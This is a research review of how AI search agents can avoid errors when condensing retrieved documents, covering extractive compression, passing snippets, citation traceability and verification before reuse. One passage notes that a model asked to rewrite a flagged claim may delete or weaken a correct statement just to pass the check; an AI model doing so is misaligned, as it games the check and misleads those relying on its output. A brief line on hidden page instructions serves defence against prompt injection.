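Checkers miss some errors and flag some sound claims, so preventing errors matters as much as finding them. Researchers have measured the effects of five changes: allowing longer notes, rewarding the faithful use of documents in training, copying text instead of rewriting it, passing original snippets to later steps, and verifying findings before the system reuses them. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of condensing one page at a time or withholding the earlier reasoning, so the case for those two changes rests on inference.

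### Copying sentences instead of rewriting them

The compressor in *EffComp* can't invent a sentence because it only copies sentences from the retrieved documents. A ranking model keeps the ten most relevant of 30 retrieved documents, and a small second model labels each sentence in them as keep or drop. Training first teaches the second model to keep sentences that contain the answer, then to also keep those that link one fact to another. On HotpotQA, this raised the share of necessary sentences it kept from 76% to 91%.

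The researchers compared EffComp with two compressors that write new text, CompAct and the abstractive version of RECOMP, on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. Three language models classified each compressed text as entailed by the original documents, contradicted by them, or neutral, meaning neither. The paper counts neutral and contradicted texts as hallucinations, and the table shows their share.

| Judge | EffComp | CompAct | RECOMP |
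|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14.0% | 18.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38.2% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.9% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| Average | 25% | 34% | 53% |

The 25% for EffComp can't be a true rate of invented content, since every sentence comes from the documents. Some documents may contradict each other, and some copied sentences may mislead when they appear together, but most of these verdicts are probably mistakes by the judges. GPT-4.1 nano labeled 38.0% of the copied texts as contradicting their own source.

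Counting neutral verdicts as errors is reasonable in principle, because "neutral" means that the documents don't support the statement, even if they don't rule it out. But a judge may also choose "neutral" because it overlooked a sentence in a long input, and Gemini chose it for 11.4% of the copied texts. If only Gemini's contradiction verdicts count, the error rates are 2.6% for EffComp, 3.0% for CompAct and 18.9% for RECOMP, so CompAct looks hardly worse than copying.

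The correction formula for checkers gives a rough estimate of the real difference. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 25% of sound texts from any compressor and catch every faulty one. The true rates would then be (0.34 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 12%, for CompAct and 37% for RECOMP. If the judges miss some faulty texts, the rates are higher. Copying still does better, but the published percentages are poor estimates of how often each method invents something.

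Copying is also fast. Answering a question, including any compression, took about 0.9 seconds with EffComp, 1.8 with the full documents, 3.6 with RECOMP and 17 with CompAct. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, EffComp's accuracy was 36.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 34.6% for the full documents, but 25.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 29.1%. EffComp was more accurate than both abstractive methods on both datasets.

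### Why copied sentences can still mislead

Suppose a report reads: "The Upper Arden dam passed its inspection. The Lower Arden dam has two cracks. It needs urgent repair." If a compressor drops the middle sentence, "It" now refers to the upper dam, so the note says the wrong dam needs urgent repair. An exact-match check misses this error because every word in the note comes from the source.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) sorts the ways copied sentences can mislead into five types. In two of them, a pronoun points to the wrong thing or to nothing. In two more, a linking word such as "but" joins two unrelated sentences or appears without the sentence it depends on. The fifth covers anything else that misleads, which could include a result copied without the sentence that restricts it.

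Copying the neighbouring sentences as well reduces this risk but makes the note longer. In *CORE*, the agent can tell a tool what it wants to know, and the tool returns a suitable passage with the surrounding text where available. The tool helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing.

### Passing original snippets to later steps

In AI-Q, copied snippets had far fewer errors than the researcher's written notes, but the orchestrator wrote the report from the notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced each note with the snippets from the pages it cited. In a separate test, they kept the notes but added a line to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information.

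They ran each version on the 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall is the share of report sentences needing a citation that are supported by the pages they cite, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
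| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| One-line instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The standard errors are large enough that recall may not have improved at all, although Hirsch and colleagues call the gains substantial. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 5.2-point difference for snippets would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points. The 95% interval would run from about −6 to +16 for snippets and from about −5 to +15 for the instruction. The strongest result is the 6.5-point rise in precision with snippets, but its interval also includes zero, though only just.

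All versions ran on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one. The results make a large loss of report quality unlikely, but they can't show which repair is better. Nobody has tested the two together.

The instruction may also have improved the citations without reducing invented content. Before the change, recall was 64.5%, so about 35 of every 100 sentences failed. Going by the shares Hirsch and colleagues traced, 30 of those failures would have begun with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported content, or 9 sentences. After the change, about 30 sentences failed, 23 of them because of the orchestrator, and about 40% of its errors were unsupported content, again 9 sentences. The estimate is rough because the original shares come from only 20 tasks.

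Both repairs require little extra computation. The instruction adds a few words to a prompt, and the snippets already exist, so using them requires no extra model calls, though it can lengthen the orchestrator's input. The researcher still selects which pages to cite, so any page it leaves out remains missing.

### Traceability as the text gets shorter

In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) tested whether citations still lead back to the source after the text is compressed. Qwen2.5-7B answered 944 questions from the ASQA dataset and cited numbered pieces of the compressed text. An entailment model then scored each citation twice, once against the compressed text and once against the original.

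Copied sentences had labels identifying their source, but RECOMP's summaries did not, so software searched for the ten source sentences most similar to the summary text and kept any that entailed it on their own. The same method was applied to LLMLingua-2, which only deletes words.

| Text given to the model | Share of source length | Citation precision against that text | Citation precision against the source |
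|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Copied sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

RECOMP's citations look the best of the four when judged against the summary, but are among the worst when judged against the source. Mody calls treating agreement with a summary as support from the original documents "attribution laundering". In one case, an answer cited a summary for the claim that the retrieved documents didn't name a killer. The summary did contain that claim, but that doesn't show the documents lacked the name.

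The 0.12 score probably understates how much support the sources contain. The test requires support from a single source sentence, so a summary that correctly combines two sentences fails, and the search can miss a paraphrase. LLMLingua-2 adds no words and still scores 0.10, which suggests that many failures occur because altered text is hard to match to a single sentence. No one has compared the scores with human judgements. On 100 questions, a second entailment model gave RECOMP 0.78 against its summaries and 0.13 against the source, so the gap doesn't depend on one checker.

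For copied sentences, shortening the text had little effect on citations but steadily removed answers:

| Share of source length | Citation precision against the source | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 51% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 26% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 11% | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 6% | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Copying therefore helps readers trace statements to their sources, but it doesn't ensure that the shortened text is complete. A developer who measured only citations could shorten the text to about a tenth of its length and not notice that the model was finding over 40% fewer of the reference answers.

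A written note could keep the same link if the condensing model attached a passage identifier to every sentence. The identifiers need checking too, because a model can attach the wrong one. Checking adds relatively little input when the model works from copied sentences. Answering and verifying took an average of 389 input tokens with copied sentences and 1,169 with the full passages, excluding compression.

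### Checking a note before the model uses it

Many checks in current systems concern only the format of a summary. The search agent in *Mosaic* (2026), for example, accepts a summary of its history if software can extract a non-empty block between the right markers. A gate that tests the content could work as follows:

1. The condensing model writes a note and attaches a source passage to each claim.
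2. A checker compares the claims with the saved pages.
3. If every claim passes, software inserts the note into the reasoning.
4. If a claim fails, the condensing model rewrites that part, and the checker tests the new version.
5. If the note fails again, software inserts the original passages instead.

Other systems already use parts of this procedure. *AgenticSum* (2026) looks for unsupported text in clinical summaries and corrects only the parts it flags. On hospital records, it received the best hallucination rating of the systems compared, 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5 where lower is better, but a small Llama model gave the ratings. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores sentences for factuality and uses the scores to choose which to keep within a length limit. Dropping a weak sentence is simpler than rewriting it, but can remove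 evidence needed to answer the question. No one appears to have published a test of the whole gate on search notes.

The number of extra calls can be estimated from the number of notes with flagged claims. Suppose a run has 20 searches, one note per search and five claims per note, and the checker flags 12% of the claims, as in the earlier correction example. If the flags are independent, 47% of the notes (1 − 0.88⁵), or about nine, would contain at least one.

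| Design | First checks | Rewrites | Second checks | Added calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace failed notes with passages | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Rewrite once, then replace | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Rewrite once, with a separate call for each claim | 100 | 9 | 45 | 154 |

Without a gate, the run makes 20 condensing calls. Even the gate design with the fewest calls doubles that number, and a completeness check, at two calls per note, would add another 40.

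The checker would flag some correct claims. These false alarms do little damage if the system responds by inserting the original passage, which only makes the input longer. Asking the model to rewrite the claim is riskier, because it may delete or weaken a correct statement to pass the check.

### Verifying findings during research

The best evidence for checking results before reuse comes from *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), a research system that splits a question into smaller ones. To find how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed, for example, the system has to identify the president before it can look for his wife. If it identified the wrong president, every later search would be about the wrong person.

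A researching model proposes an answer to each smaller question and cites passages. Software checks the type of answer and, in most cases, whether every required fact has a passage attached. A separate verifier model then judges whether the passages support the answer and whether they rule out plausible alternatives. If either judgement is negative, the researching model gets the reason and can try again, up to five times.

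Turali and colleagues ran the system with and without the verifier and the citation checks. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Answering the questions in FRAMES and MoNaCo requires facts from several sources, and the MoNaCo scores are F1.

| Benchmark | Without verification | With verification | Median input tokens without | Median input tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
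| BrowseComp-Plus, 150 questions | 57.3% | 73.3% | 453,000 | 1,042,000 |
| FRAMES, 200 questions | 69.5% | 79.5% | 35,000 | 125,000 |
| MoNaCo, 200 questions | 0.517 | 0.583 | 47,000 | 288,000 |

The gain on BrowseComp-Plus is 24 questions, about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Input rises to 2.3 times as many tokens on BrowseComp-Plus and six times as many on MoNaCo. The verifier accounts for only about 3% of the input tokens on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the extra input comes from the new research that follows a rejection.

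That research also contributes to the benefit, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Of 101 findings that the verifier accepted after an earlier rejection, 40 had a new answer and 37 had the same answer with different sources. But more effort alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Allowing the researching model four times as many turns, with verification on in both cases, used 2.8 times as much input and added only 2.7 points.

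Allowing more verification retries didn't steadily improve accuracy, which was 67.3% with one retry, 72.0% with two, 73.3% with five and 66.0% with ten. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop at ten may be partly chance. When the retries run out, the system can store the rejected answer with a warning, but the usual summaries given to later steps omit the warning. Such answers were rare with five retries on BrowseComp-Plus (2 of 666 findings) but more common on MoNaCo (6.5%).

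The measures assess answers rather than notes. Turali and colleagues also counted correct answers whose content appeared in the saved evidence. With verification, these rose from 54.7% to 70.7% of all BrowseComp-Plus questions. Among correct answers alone, the share with content in the evidence barely changed, from about 95% to 96%, so verification mainly produced more correct answers. The verifier also tests only one answer to one question, so it could miss an invented detail elsewhere in a note.

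People can check the findings themselves when there are few enough. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that documents the careers of medical researchers. A small model condenses each page, a larger one writes the findings, and the design calls for a source that staff can open. Two staff members reviewed 507 findings about ten researchers, and both accepted or edited 81.7% of them. Nearly half of the other 93 had a weak, missing or broken source.

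The review took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, compared with an estimated 15 hours to assemble a record by hand. Each researcher had about 44 findings, which leaves roughly 19 seconds per finding. A reviewer can confirm a grant or a job title in that time, but would have trouble finding a missing condition in a long article.

### Condensing pages separately and withholding the earlier reasoning

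The low error rates for single-page summaries in Hirsch and colleagues' study are a reason to condense each page separately, but the systems they compared also differed in other ways. A fair test would have the same model condense the same pages, once separately and once together. With ten pages per search, 20 searches would require 200 condensing calls instead of 20, though the total page text would stay about the same and the calls could run in parallel. Combining the notes and finding disagreements between pages would then happen in the main reasoning, so some errors may only move to that later step.

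Withholding the earlier reasoning from the condensing model is also a sensible precaution, though it has not been tested directly. According to *Search More, Think Less*, giving the condensing model a goal makes the evidence more targeted. However, a goal alone may not be enough to distinguish, for example, two dams with similar names. A compromise is to supply the names and dates needed to identify the subject and leave out any proposed answer. This shortens the input, so the main drawback is that the note may be less relevant.

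*SimpleSearch-VL* compared different models for condensing pages, but measured only the effect on answers and speed. Its agent scored about 2 points higher when trained to condense pages itself than when it used either of two separate summarisers, and it was 28.5% faster than with the smaller summariser on the same amount of hardware. However, the agent then relies on the same memory for condensing and reasoning, so it may be less likely to detect a note that repeats an error from that memory.

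### Leaving the documents uncondensed

The most direct way to avoid condensing errors is to give the answering model the original text. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can run on their own computers, dropped its summarising step because the summaries lost numbers that the questions required. The answering model usually noticed that the numbers were missing and declined to answer. An earlier improvement to the search had raised the share of relevant papers found from 0.44 to 0.73, but answer accuracy had risen by only 0.075. The new version passes on the original text, which uses more tokens. The paper doesn't report how much removing the step improved accuracy.

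Full documents don't always lead to better answers. In *EffComp*'s tests on 500 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini scored 35.8% with 30 full documents and 35.0% with the copied sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.0% and 45.0%. Oddly, the stronger model did worse than GPT-4o mini with the full documents, and the paper doesn't explain why. Part of the reason could be that Claude declined to answer more often with the full documents, since a refusal counts as wrong.

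Keeping web pages out of the main reasoning can also improve security. In Arvan and colleagues' system, only the small model reads raw pages, so instructions that an attacker hides in a page don't directly reach the model that plans and writes.

The size of the context window limits how often a system can skip condensing. A window of 128,000 tokens leaves at most 6,400 tokens for each of 20 searches, before counting the reasoning. That is enough for several short passages but not for one web page of 8,000 tokens. A system could insert short documents unchanged and condense only the long ones, keeping the full pages where the model can reopen them. The results so far reasonably support this mixed design, but it needs its own test.
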